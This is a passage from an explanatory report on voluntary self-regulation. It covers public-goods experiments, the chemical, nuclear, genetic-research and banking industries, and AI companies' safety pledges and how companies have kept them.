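Freedom to move between groups is not enough by itself to sustain contributions. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2009), in *Voting with Feet*, describe an earlier experiment by Ehrhart and Keser in which players moved freely between groups, none of which allowed punishment. The generous players kept moving away from the free riders, who kept following them, and contributions declined.

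To find out how much self-selection mattered when one group could punish, Gürerk and his colleagues repeated their experiment without rewards. In eight sessions of twelve players each, players again migrated to the punishing group. By the last round 88 of the 96 players were in that group; 87 of them contributed all 20 points and the other contributed 19.

The researchers then ran eight more sessions with new players. Each round, they assigned these players to groups based on the choices the first players had made. The punishing groups had the same rules and grew at the same rate as before, but their members had not chosen to join.

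| Punishing groups | Players chose | Researchers assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution in round 1 | 13.2 | 8.7 |
| Average contribution over 30 rounds | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Chance that a member punished someone who gave less, rounds 1–5 | 81% | 44% |

Average contributions also varied far more among the assigned groups, with a standard deviation of about 6 points, compared with less than 1 among the groups that players had chosen. A third set of sessions, with fixed groups of six, did no better than the assigned groups that grew, so starting small does not explain the chosen groups' success.

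If members of a voluntary programme with penalties behave better than outsiders, the penalties may explain only part of the difference. A government that forced the outsiders to join might therefore see less improvement than it expected.

The volunteers also cooperated more than theory predicted. Gürerk and colleagues modelled a population in which some players disliked unequal earnings and the rest cared only about their own. Under plausible assumptions, the punishing group could sustain contributions with at most two purely selfish members, however large it grew. About a third of the subjects in an earlier experiment were classed as free riders, which would be four in a population of twelve. Yet nearly everyone joined the punishing groups, and the groups kept cooperating.

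### Stating the standard first

Players in these experiments could punish one another but had no way to say how much they thought a member should contribute. *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, a discussion paper by Fehr and Williams (2018), added a way to do so in some groups. Each member privately told the computer how many points everyone should contribute, and the computer then showed the whole group the average answer. Members did not have to contribute that amount.

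The main experiment had 128 participants, mostly students in Zurich, in eleven populations of nine to twelve. After five rounds of an ordinary contribution game, they played 20 rounds in which they could move freely among four groups:

- One had no punishment and no stated norm.
- One let members punish one another but had no stated norm.
- One combined a stated norm with punishment by fellow members.
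- One combined a stated norm with punishment by a single member, whom the others elected each round. All members shared the cost of the punishments.

Each player again had 20 points to contribute. The joint account grew by half, and each point spent on punishment took 3 points from the punished player. The table gives the percentage of players in each group.

| Round | No punishment | Peers punish, no stated norm | Peers punish, stated norm | Elected member punishes, stated norm |
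|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 2 | 36 | 26 |
| 3 | 14 | 3 | 34 | 48 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 30 | 63 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 41 | 55 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 | 41 | 55 |

Punishment without a stated norm never attracted more than 4 per cent of players. Nearly everyone soon joined one of the two groups that combined punishment with a stated norm, with about 45 per cent of them choosing punishment by peers and 55 per cent choosing an elected punisher. Most players in each of the eleven populations ended up in the same group. In four populations, every player ended up under an elected punisher, and in one other, most did. In the remaining six, at least two-thirds chose punishment by peers.

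Both kinds of group avoided the very poor start seen in the earlier experiments. Average contributions were about 90 per cent of the maximum in round 1 and soon approached 100 per cent. The group with an elected punisher achieved roughly 80 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation in its first round.

The stated norms were demanding, and members followed them. In the first five rounds, more than 80 per cent of players with peer punishment were in groups whose average request was at least 18 of the 20 points. Contributions matched the average request almost exactly.

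Peers punished 96 per cent of below-average contributions, while elected members punished 65 per cent, mostly because they overlooked small shortfalls. But peers also punished 8 per cent of those who had contributed the average or more, compared with 3 per cent under elected punishers. Of the first elected punishers, 87 per cent had been the most generous members of their group in the opening five rounds.

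### What the stated norm adds

In a further experiment, Fehr and Williams removed the question about what everyone should contribute, leaving three groups. In round 1, 63 per cent of players chose the group without punishment, up from 37 per cent in the earlier experiment. That group still emptied, but far more slowly, and in the last five rounds players were split about 30 to 70 between the group with peer punishment and the group with elected punishers.

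Punishment by peers suffered most from the lack of a stated norm. Its contributions and earnings were lower than with a norm for the first 12 rounds, whereas the group with an elected punisher was worse off for three rounds at most. An elected punisher can apply a single standard even if nobody has announced one. Peers probably gain more from having a norm stated beforehand because each may have a different idea of what deserves punishment.

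A stated norm may also make up for a lack of volunteers over time. When Fehr and Williams assigned another 128 players to groups, these players contributed less than the volunteers at first, but their contributions were indistinguishable from the volunteers' after round 12. Assigned players in *Voting with Feet* had no stated norm, and their contributions averaged well below the volunteers' over the whole game. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

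Without punishment, however, the stated norm seems to have no effect on contributions. In *The Dynamics of Norm Formation and Norm Decay*, Fehr and Schurtenberger (2017) compared a contribution game in which players were asked what everyone should give with the same game without the question. According to Fehr and Williams, contributions did not differ.

This finding is less encouraging than the one from Berkeley, where even a plain suggestion on the screen raised contributions for a few rounds. Fehr and Williams deliberately excluded conversation because people who talk may come to like one another or worry about their reputations outside the laboratory. Their finding therefore concerns a number on a screen and provides little evidence about promises that people make face to face.

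Fehr and Williams did not offer players a group with a stated norm and no punishment because of the earlier result. Players avoided groups that had punishment but no stated norm, but nobody knows how many would have chosen a group with a norm and no punishment. They might well have tried one for a few rounds.

### Who wants formal penalties?

Members of real associations can vote to change rules they dislike, but players in the experiments described so far could only move to another group. *Voting on Sanctioning Institutions in Open and Closed Communities* (Cobo-Reyes, Katz and colleagues, 2019) examined whether people vote for different penalties when others can come and go.

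Each session had two groups of five, and members started with informal sanctions, which let them pay to reduce one another's earnings. From round 6 they voted every five rounds on whether to keep these or adopt formal ones. Under formal sanctions, each member paid a fee of 5 points a round and an automatic fine of 80 per cent of whatever they did not contribute. In half the sessions, members could also switch groups after each round.

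| Share voting for informal sanctions in the last three votes | Nobody can move | Players can move |
|---|---|---|
| Players who began in groups with high contributions | 84% | 54% |
| Players who began in groups with low contributions | 33% | 46% |

Members of a successful closed group were content to police one another, but many wanted automatic fines once strangers could join, presumably because a newcomer might not share the group's habits. A trade association that has relied for years on mutual disapproval may likewise want written penalties when new firms enter the industry.

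Contributions were higher on average under formal sanctions, but players did not systematically move towards groups that had them. Both kinds of group could punish in this experiment, so the result does not contradict the migration that Gürerk found. The result does suggest that once free riders face some penalty, making the penalty stricter or more official may attract few additional members.

### Expulsion

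Groups can also decide who stays. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005), sixteen players each had 10 experimental dollars a round for 15 rounds. Every dollar a player contributed paid 20 cents to each of the sixteen. After every round except the last, members saw a record of one another's contributions and could vote to expel anyone. If at least half agreed, the expelled player spent the remaining rounds in a second group, where players had only 5 dollars each and could not vote.

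Members depended very heavily on the group, in Hechter's sense. If all sixteen contributed everything, each earned 32 dollars a round. A member who kept the 10 dollars would earn 40, a gain of 8. But an expelled player earned only 5 dollars a round if nobody in the second group contributed, a loss of 27 dollars in each remaining round.

Without expulsion, average contributions fell from 67 per cent of the maximum in round 1 to 8 per cent in round 15. When the same players then played with expulsion, contributions started at 83 per cent and rose to about 98 per cent by round 12. Average contributions were higher with expulsion even when the researchers counted the expelled players.

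These groups used expulsion sparingly, removing an average of 4.5 of their sixteen members. Every expelled player was either the lowest contributor or was expelled together with the lowest contributor. In separate sessions where players played two games with expulsion, groups expelled an average of 2.25 members in the first game and 1.25 in the second.

Members who contributed less voted against low contributors more often than generous members did. They look much like Heckathorn's hypocrites, and their votes counted as much as anyone else's.

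Expulsion does cost the remaining members money. Most expelled players had contributed something in the round before leaving, just over $6 on average. If those contributions had continued, each remaining member would have received about $1.20 a round from them.

The effect also depended on a continuing threat of expulsion. An earlier working-paper version, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004), describes an exceptionally sharp fall in contributions in the last round, when expulsion was no longer possible. Weeks of good conduct by a firm that fears expulsion would likewise be weak evidence that it had come to believe in the standard.

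Cinyabuguma and colleagues point out that expulsion does not work for goods such as clean air or national defence. A group that expels a polluter cannot stop the polluter from breathing the clean air.

### When outsiders share the benefit

The experiments by Gürerk and by Fehr and Williams have the same limitation. Players could leave a group without paying a fee, but they then lost access to its joint account, so only members benefited from cooperation.

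If the joint account also paid outsiders, the incentive to stay would become an incentive to leave. If twelve players are in the punishing group in *Voting with Feet* and all contribute everything, each earns 52 points. A player who moves to the empty group earns 40, a loss of 12. If the joint account pays outsiders as well, the 220 points contributed by the other eleven pay each of the twelve about 29.3. The player who left then earns 40 + 29.3 = 69.3, a gain of 17.3.

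Many cases lie between these two. If outsiders receive a fraction *f* of what the joint account pays each member, a member who leaves earns 40 + 29.3*f*. In this example, a selfish member would leave once *f* exceeds about 0.41, because leaving then earns more than the 52 points from staying. If outsiders receive the full benefit, the group would have to add a member-only benefit worth 17.3 points to keep that member.

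Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested the harder case, in which players can free-ride on other people's membership. They note that earlier experiments, including the one by Gürerk and his colleagues, did not allow this. In their experiment, four players shared the joint account whether or not they belonged to the body that punished.

Each of the 20 rounds had three steps. Players first said whether they were willing to join a sanctioning body. The willing players then voted on whether to set it up, and a single "no" blocked it. Finally, all four players decided how much to contribute. If the body existed, its members shared its running cost, and any member who held points back lost them as a fine. Outsiders paid neither the cost nor the fine.

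In an invented example that shows the temptation to be an outsider, four players have 20 points each. Every point contributed gives each player 0.6 points, and the body costs 2 points to run. Members contribute all their points and outsiders contribute none.

| Members of the body | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| 2 | 23 | 44 |
| 3 | 35.3 | 56 |
| 4 | 47.5 | – |

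Two selfish players would set up the body, because doing so would raise their earnings from 20 points to 23. A third would stay out, because joining would reduce that player's earnings from 44 to 35.3. The theory therefore predicts a body of two with two free riders, for the same reason that Barrett expects self-enforcing treaties to have few members.

By the final rounds, between 70 and 100 per cent of groups set up a sanctioning body, and on average about three-quarters of these bodies included all four players. When someone stayed out, the willing players often refused to go ahead, even though they would have earned more with a partial body than with none. Kosfeld and his colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal outcomes.

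By refusing to cooperate unless everyone joined, the willing players made the shared benefit depend on membership, which gave potential free riders a reason to join. In the example, a player who joins earns 47.5 points, while one who stays out earns 56 if the other three go ahead and 20 if they do not. Staying out is better only if the chance that the others will go ahead is above about 76 per cent.

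As with Barrett's treaties, purely selfish players could not make this threat credibly, but people who resent free riders can, and the experiment suggests there are enough of them to matter. However, the three willing players in the example each give up 15.3 points when they refuse, and nobody receives anything from the joint account. Kosfeld and his colleagues warn that the risk of ending up with no institution is much higher than standard theory predicts.

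These data therefore support, with qualifications, the view that sanctions attract members when outsiders share the benefit. Most groups eventually bound all their members, but they did so by insisting on full membership, and players could not go back to earning more by free riding if the others kept their word. In the experiments by Gürerk and by Fehr and Williams, a punishing group could begin with a few enthusiasts and attract the rest by its success. When outsiders share the benefit, that success would make staying outside more profitable.

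Insisting on full membership is also easier with four players than with forty, since one refusal can stop the whole arrangement. Governments do not always insist on it. Kosfeld and his colleagues recall that when the United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, Australia's environment minister, Robert Hill, doubted that the treaty could succeed without the Americans. The other parties still brought it into force.

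Real members also know less about one another than these players did. In most of the experiments, players saw exactly what each member of their group had contributed, and under the formal schemes the fine followed automatically. A firm considering a voluntary programme cannot be sure that the programme will catch competitors that cheat, so the threat of punishment gives a conditional cooperator less reason to join. Fehr and Williams leave open how their groups would have fared if information about others' behaviour had been unreliable and costly to obtain.

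## What happened in chemicals, nuclear power, genetic research and banking

Since 1987, the federal government has required larger American chemical plants to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, so the industry is easier to check than most. Several research teams have used these reports to compare firms that joined Responsible Care with firms that did not.

### A velvet glove

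In 1984 a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

The programme has ten principles and six codes, which together list more than 100 management practices. They specify procedures but not the results a firm must achieve. The pollution code, for example, requires "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet this requirement by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

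Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. According to Nash, firms at first had no deadline for putting the codes into practice, and only a hired consultant knew each firm's progress. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its stated policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had expelled nobody by the time King and Lenox wrote.

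Antitrust law was partly responsible for this leniency, because it limits how far competing firms can punish one another. Lenox (2003) notes in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that fines are likely to worry antitrust authorities.

The association became stricter from 1996, when it set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of lagging firms to a committee of its board. From 1998 each firm had to publish at least one goal and report its progress, and in 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of the codes and send them the list. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so their study covers the programme in its most lenient period, though even then it combined appeals with some informal pressure.

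### Who joined

King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and calculated how much a plant of a given size in a given line of business would be expected to emit each year, because large plants emit more than small ones and some products are dirtier to make than others. A plant's score is the difference between its actual and expected emissions, and a firm's score is the average for its plants, weighted by their size.

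Responsible Care included 130 of the firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members owned about a third of the facilities. They tended to be larger and better known than other firms and to specialize more in chemicals. They also polluted more than other firms of their size and line of business, and they worked in more polluting parts of the industry.

These two groups probably had different reasons to join. A company like DuPont has such a large stake in the industry's reputation that improving it may be worthwhile even if others contribute nothing. A heavy polluter gains some protection, because after an accident it can tell a court or a journalist that it was following accepted practice.

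Unlike the five-firm programme in the earlier example, Responsible Care did not unravel. Lenox thinks that some large firms kept it going because they would have suffered most if it had failed. Its low requirements probably also helped. Firms that joined or left after 1990 resembled the existing members, and King and Lenox found no sign that clean firms were leaving to avoid being associated with dirty ones.

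### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox compared how much members and non-members improved their scores each year from 1990 to 1996. A negative number in the table means members improved more slowly. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Method | Members' yearly improvement relative to non-members | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Main regression, firms | −0.045 | −0.072 to −0.018 |
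| Fixed effects, firms | −0.070 | −0.148 to 0.008 |
| Main regression, facilities | −0.021 | −0.037 to −0.005 |
| Fixed effects, facilities | −0.009 | −0.050 to 0.032 |

The differences are small. A firm's yearly improvement had a standard deviation of about 0.4, so a difference of 0.045 is roughly a ninth of that. But members improved less than non-members in both main regressions, by more than chance would easily explain. Neither fixed-effects estimate is statistically significant.

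The main regression compares members with non-members of similar size, emissions, visibility and specialization. Its results can be misleading if the two groups differ in some lasting way that isn't in the data. For example, members may have had older plants that were harder to clean up, in which case the effect of the plants' age would look like a failure of Responsible Care.

A fixed-effects regression removes lasting differences between firms by comparing each firm when it was a member with the same firm when it was not. Most members of Responsible Care had belonged since 1990, when this part of the study began, so they provide no such comparison. The fixed-effects estimates therefore depend on the few that joined late or left early.

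"Not significant" therefore means that there were too few of these firms to show whether membership had an effect. At firm level, the fixed-effects estimate is less precise than the main one but worse for Responsible Care, and its range almost rules out a benefit. At facility level, the range allows for a modest effect in either direction.

King and Lenox also ran a second, more informative analysis. It begins in 1987, before the programme existed, so nearly every member can be compared with its own earlier record. After 1990 the yearly reduction in emissions rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. The gap remained significant in the fixed-effects version.

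This does not prove that Responsible Care slowed its members down. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have turned critics' attention to the firms that stayed out, pushing them to improve. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members were getting cleaner too, but no faster than non-members.

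### Plants that joined because of their owners

A remaining difficulty is that a firm may join because it is struggling to reduce pollution and wants advice, in which case its slow progress would be a reason for joining, not a result. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to address this problem by using the fact that firms decide whether to join, while the pollution comes from their individual plants.

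Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated the effect of Responsible Care membership itself by using local regulatory pressure on a firm's other plants, along with facts such as whether the firm had belonged to the industry's trade association before 1989. For example, if local regulators pressed Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care would cost Dow less because it had to do that work anyway. If Dow then joined, its plant in Louisiana would also become a member's plant, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

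An analysis of 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 found that membership in the voluntary programme did not reduce pollution per employee on average. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants produced 7 to 9 per cent more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than comparable plants. The final estimates, published in 2013 and based on 3,278 plants, were that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so this increase was equivalent to about four years of cuts.

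The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not make it easier to cut pollution in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this statistically, but it is an awkward assumption for large firms with many similar plants. The size of the effect also changed considerably between the two versions. The more secure finding is that neither version, and neither of King and Lenox's analyses, detected any benefit for pollution.

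### Fewer accidents

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. When they instead compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate was 0.66, which still implied savings of $180 million a year.

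If both sets of results are right, the same code, with the same weak enforcement, made plants safer but no cleaner. The most likely explanation is that preventing accidents is in a firm's own interest. An explosion wrecks the firm's plant and may kill its staff, while people downwind bear most of the harm from routine emissions. A firm will therefore use good advice on preventing explosions even without the threat of a penalty.

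This would also explain a pattern Nash describes in interviews at 16 mid-sized member firms. Some managers called Responsible Care a "whole new way of thinking", and others said it had changed little beyond their paperwork. But all 16 firms had begun to audit the safety practices of the companies that carried their chemicals. Auditing a carrier is cheaper than rebuilding a production line, and a carrier's accident can damage the manufacturer's reputation.

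Responsible Care may also have achieved its founders' main aim, which was to protect chemical firms from the effects of one another's accidents. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one firm's accident did to the others grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank once Responsible Care was set up. King and Lenox had already observed that a fishers' union must protect the actual fish, whereas a trade association can protect its members by influencing public opinion.

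### Distributors who could not afford to leave

Chemical manufacturers could punish their distributors by refusing to do business with them. The distributors were tired of separate audits by every supplier, so their association introduced a common code and required all members to accept outside verification. It expelled three firms in 1995 and ended the membership of nine more that refused the on-site audits it introduced in 1998.

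This association could be much stricter than the manufacturers' because a distributor that left might have to prove itself to each supplier again. In Hechter's terms, the manufacturers' power over their distributors had made the distributors dependent on their own association. But Nash knew of no study that tested whether the stricter code had made distribution safer. The association also kept the names of the firms it expelled secret, which must have spared them much of the embarrassment.

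The threat of expulsion can also change who joins. *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade association programmes and found that dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, but that programmes prepared to expel members could avoid attracting the worst polluters. This would make sense if some firms join to hide poor performance, since membership is less useful to them if they expect to be found out. But with only four programmes, other differences between the industries could explain the pattern.

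### Outside auditors arrive

Responsible Care changed after the early studies appeared. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme's vice president, Terry Yosie, said it was seriously considering the research and other criticism. It had replaced its codes with a modern management system and introduced a security programme that outsiders would verify.

Certification by independent auditors became compulsory in 2005, and all members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007. If poor monitoring had been the main problem, members' plants should then have begun to improve faster than other plants.

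Third-party certification does not appear to have reduced emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Such results can conceal a small improvement, but both held up under several methods.

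One reason may be that the auditors checked whether a firm had a system for setting goals and pursuing them. They visited its headquarters and a sample of its plants, but the firm could pass without reaching any particular level of emissions. Better inspection makes members comply with the standard as written, and this standard still did not specify how clean a plant had to be.

By 2002, the law also required most of what the auditors could enforce, from members and non-members alike. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite an estimate that government rules covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by then, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

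Andrew King himself is more hopeful. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he credits the industry with responding constructively, "after some initial resistance", by bringing in outside verification and a system for disciplining and helping firms that did not comply. He cites his own later research, which found that members were more likely to have management systems that reduced the generation of toxic chemicals. That research came out in 2005, the year certification began, so it can't show what certification achieved. The two later studies are better evidence of its effect.

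### Nuclear power's gorilla in the closet

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It sends teams of experts, many of them borrowed from other operators, to inspect and rate each plant. The chief executives then meet in private and learn how their plants compare.

Joseph Rees, who studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), considered it highly successful in making plants safer. One reason, reflected in his title, is that another bad accident anywhere might have closed the whole industry, so every operator had a large stake in how the worst one behaved.

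Nuclear operators faced what looks like the same embarrassment that failed to clean up the chemical industry, but there were far fewer of them. Most were also local monopolies at the time, so an operator that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less. Operators could not easily leave the institute, because the industry's mutual insurer required them to belong. The insurer also took the institute's ratings into account when setting premiums.

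Nuclear plant operators also faced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant. Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had twice chosen to share its assessment of a plant with the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Peers persuade and the state holds the severe penalties, an arrangement that resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

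At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked only after the regulator had acted. The institute criticized the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then sent the owner's directors a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left.

Researchers cannot easily tell how much of the industry's improvement the institute caused. The regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every operator belonged to the institute, so there are no non-members to compare with. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know what each firm is doing and have no reason to protect it. These could be regulators, independent certifiers, or journalists and campaigners who publish what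 they find.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

The strongest case for moral suasion comes from genetic research. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying, say, genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* in which they asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would have combined DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses with DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They threatened no penalty and had no authority over anyone else's laboratory.

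The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments, but that nobody should yet attempt the most dangerous ones. No violation of the pause is known, and Berg later recalled that all scientists had observed it.

Nobody inspected the laboratories, so this record relies partly on the memories of people who were proud of it. It is still believable, because scientists do experiments to publish them, and a secret breach would have been nearly pointless. Publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach to the colleagues whose respect they wanted.

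The request was also easy to follow. It covered a narrow set of experiments, few laboratories could yet do them, and a delay of some months hurt nobody's career much if all their rivals were waiting too. Several of the signatories were among those rivals. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had helped to invent the method, and Berg had already put off an experiment when a colleague objected to it. The appeal was more persuasive because the signatories were giving up more than their audience.

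The letter asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee and draw up guidelines. The NIH created the committee in October 1974 and issued the guidelines in June 1976. Researchers with NIH grants had to follow them or risk losing the money. The NIH made no such threat during the pause, but a scientist who expected to apply for a grant the next year may well have considered how breaking the pause would look to the NIH.

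Moral pressure therefore worked for a few months, while the research community worked out a rule that funders could enforce. It is unclear how long it would have lasted alone. By 1977 laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene, which had obvious commercial value, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier molecule that the funder had not yet certified. The researchers said that they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant genes into two patients abroad without his university's approval, and lost research grants as a result.

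Those two breaches happened under rules with penalties, whereas the pause had no penalties and no known breaches. But by the time of the breaches, many more people could do the experiments and the rewards for doing them first were much greater, so this difference doesn't show that the penalties did harm.

### The bankers leave

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was a group of banks that promised to cut the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050, meaning that removals from the atmosphere would balance any greenhouse gases still emitted. The United Nations Environment Programme's finance initiative convened the alliance in April 2021 with 43 banks, and membership later grew to more than 140.

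A new member had 18 months to set its first targets for 2030 and another 18 months to set targets for the rest of a list of carbon-intensive sectors, such as oil, coal and steel. It then had to report its progress every year. The alliance's harshest penalty for a bank that fell short was expulsion, and any bank could leave simply by announcing that it had done so.

Reluctant members had leverage from the beginning. In 2022 a United Nations climate campaign linked to the alliance tightened its criteria on fossil fuels, and some large American banks reportedly considered leaving. The umbrella group for financial alliances then dropped its requirement that members work with the campaign. Some keen members were also unhappy, and GLS Bank, a German ethical lender, left in 2023 because other members kept financing new fossil fuel projects.

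The main departures took nine months:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 to early January 2025 | Goldman Sachs leaves, followed by Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase |
| January 2025 | The six largest Canadian banks leave |
| February and March 2025 | Macquarie of Australia and several large Japanese banks leave |
| April 2025 | The remaining members vote to loosen the standard |
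| July and August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
| Late August 2025 | The alliance suspends its activities and asks members to vote on its future |
| October 2025 | The alliance closes, leaving its guidance online |

Before the April vote, members' targets had to be consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Afterwards, members could aim for well below 2°C while striving for 1.5°C. The five-firm example supports this concession, but it came after the largest American banks had left, and the big European banks left anyway.

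The most common explanation for the collapse is American politics. Membership had begun to carry a penalty for the biggest American banks. Republican state attorneys general had been investigating them since 2022, and Texas had threatened to exclude banks from its public bond business over their climate policies. Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, and all six of the largest American banks had left by about two weeks before he took office.

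Others argue that the promise had become too expensive. The 2030 targets were getting closer, oil and gas lending was profitable, and the wider economy was not cutting emissions fast enough for a bank to meet its targets without turning customers away. Wells Fargo abandoned its own 2050 goal for financed emissions within months of leaving, which suggests it objected to more than membership in the alliance. Many other banks said they would keep their targets and no longer needed the group.

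Alternatively, the promise may never have changed banks' lending much. In *Business as Usual*, a 2024 working paper, the economists Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found that banks with net-zero commitments had not cut their lending to high-emission sectors any more than other banks had. If so, banks mainly gained a better reputation from membership, and they had little reason to stay once that reputation became a liability in Washington and Texas.

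Politics explains the timing of the American departures far better than cost does, because the targets were no more expensive in January than in October. It explains the later European departures less well, although those banks also do business in the United States. Barclays said that with most global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work, which closely matches the standard account of unravelling.

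Heavier penalties would not have saved the alliance, because a bank could have left to avoid them. It would have lost little, since the alliance mainly produced guidance, which anyone could read.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Member-only benefits | Monitoring | Penalty | Cost of leaving | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | Logo, association services, some cover after accidents | Self-assessment; optional outside review from 1994 | Embarrassment before peers; expulsion threatened but not used | Loss of the association's services | No faster cuts in pollution; probably fewer accidents |
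| Responsible Care after certification | As before, plus a certificate | Compulsory audits of management systems | Loss of certificate or membership | As before | No detectable further effect on emissions or accidents |
| Chemical distributors' code | One audit in place of many; easier dealings with suppliers | Compulsory outside verification | Suspension and expulsion, both used | Possible loss of suppliers | Twelve firms expelled; effect on safety unknown |
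| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Access to insurance; technical advice | Regular inspections and ratings by experts | Embarrassment, higher premiums, disclosure to the regulator | Loss of insurance | Safer plants, according to Rees, with help from the regulator |
| Recombinant DNA pause | None beyond colleagues' respect | None, but scientists publish their results | Disapproval; possible trouble with funders | Loss of standing | No known breach in about seven months |
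| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Guidance and a green reputation | Published targets and yearly reports | Removal from the list of members | Some bad publicity, and for American banks political relief | Closed in 2025 after its largest members left |

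## What AI companies have promised and how they have kept to it

AI companies' safety pledges resemble the bankers' alliance more than the nuclear institute, because a company that abandons a pledge loses little except goodwill. Companies have made three joint pledges so far. Seven American companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies signed over the following year. Sixteen companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. Many of these companies also have their own safety frameworks, which they can change without asking anyone.

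| Promise | Who checks | What a breach costs | How a company gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nobody officially; outsiders can read what companies publish | Bad publicity | It stops following them; they also lapse once regulations cover the same issues |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company, which promises to be open about its progress | Bad publicity | It stops following them, or changes the thresholds in its own framework |
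| A company's own safety framework | Its staff and board, and sometimes an outside reviewer | Bad publicity and unhappy staff | It publishes a new version |
| White House Accord, 2026 | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its board | Bad publicity | It stops following it |

California, New York and the European Union have begun to require some developers to publish frameworks, but the table describes only the voluntary promises.

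### Eight commitments to the White House

The 2023 signatories promised to test their models before release, partly by red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also promised to share information about risks, reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognize AI-generated sound and images, and protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves, so anyone who steals them can run the model. The remaining commitments were to report publicly on each model, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

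The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then available. It therefore didn't cover a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

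| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
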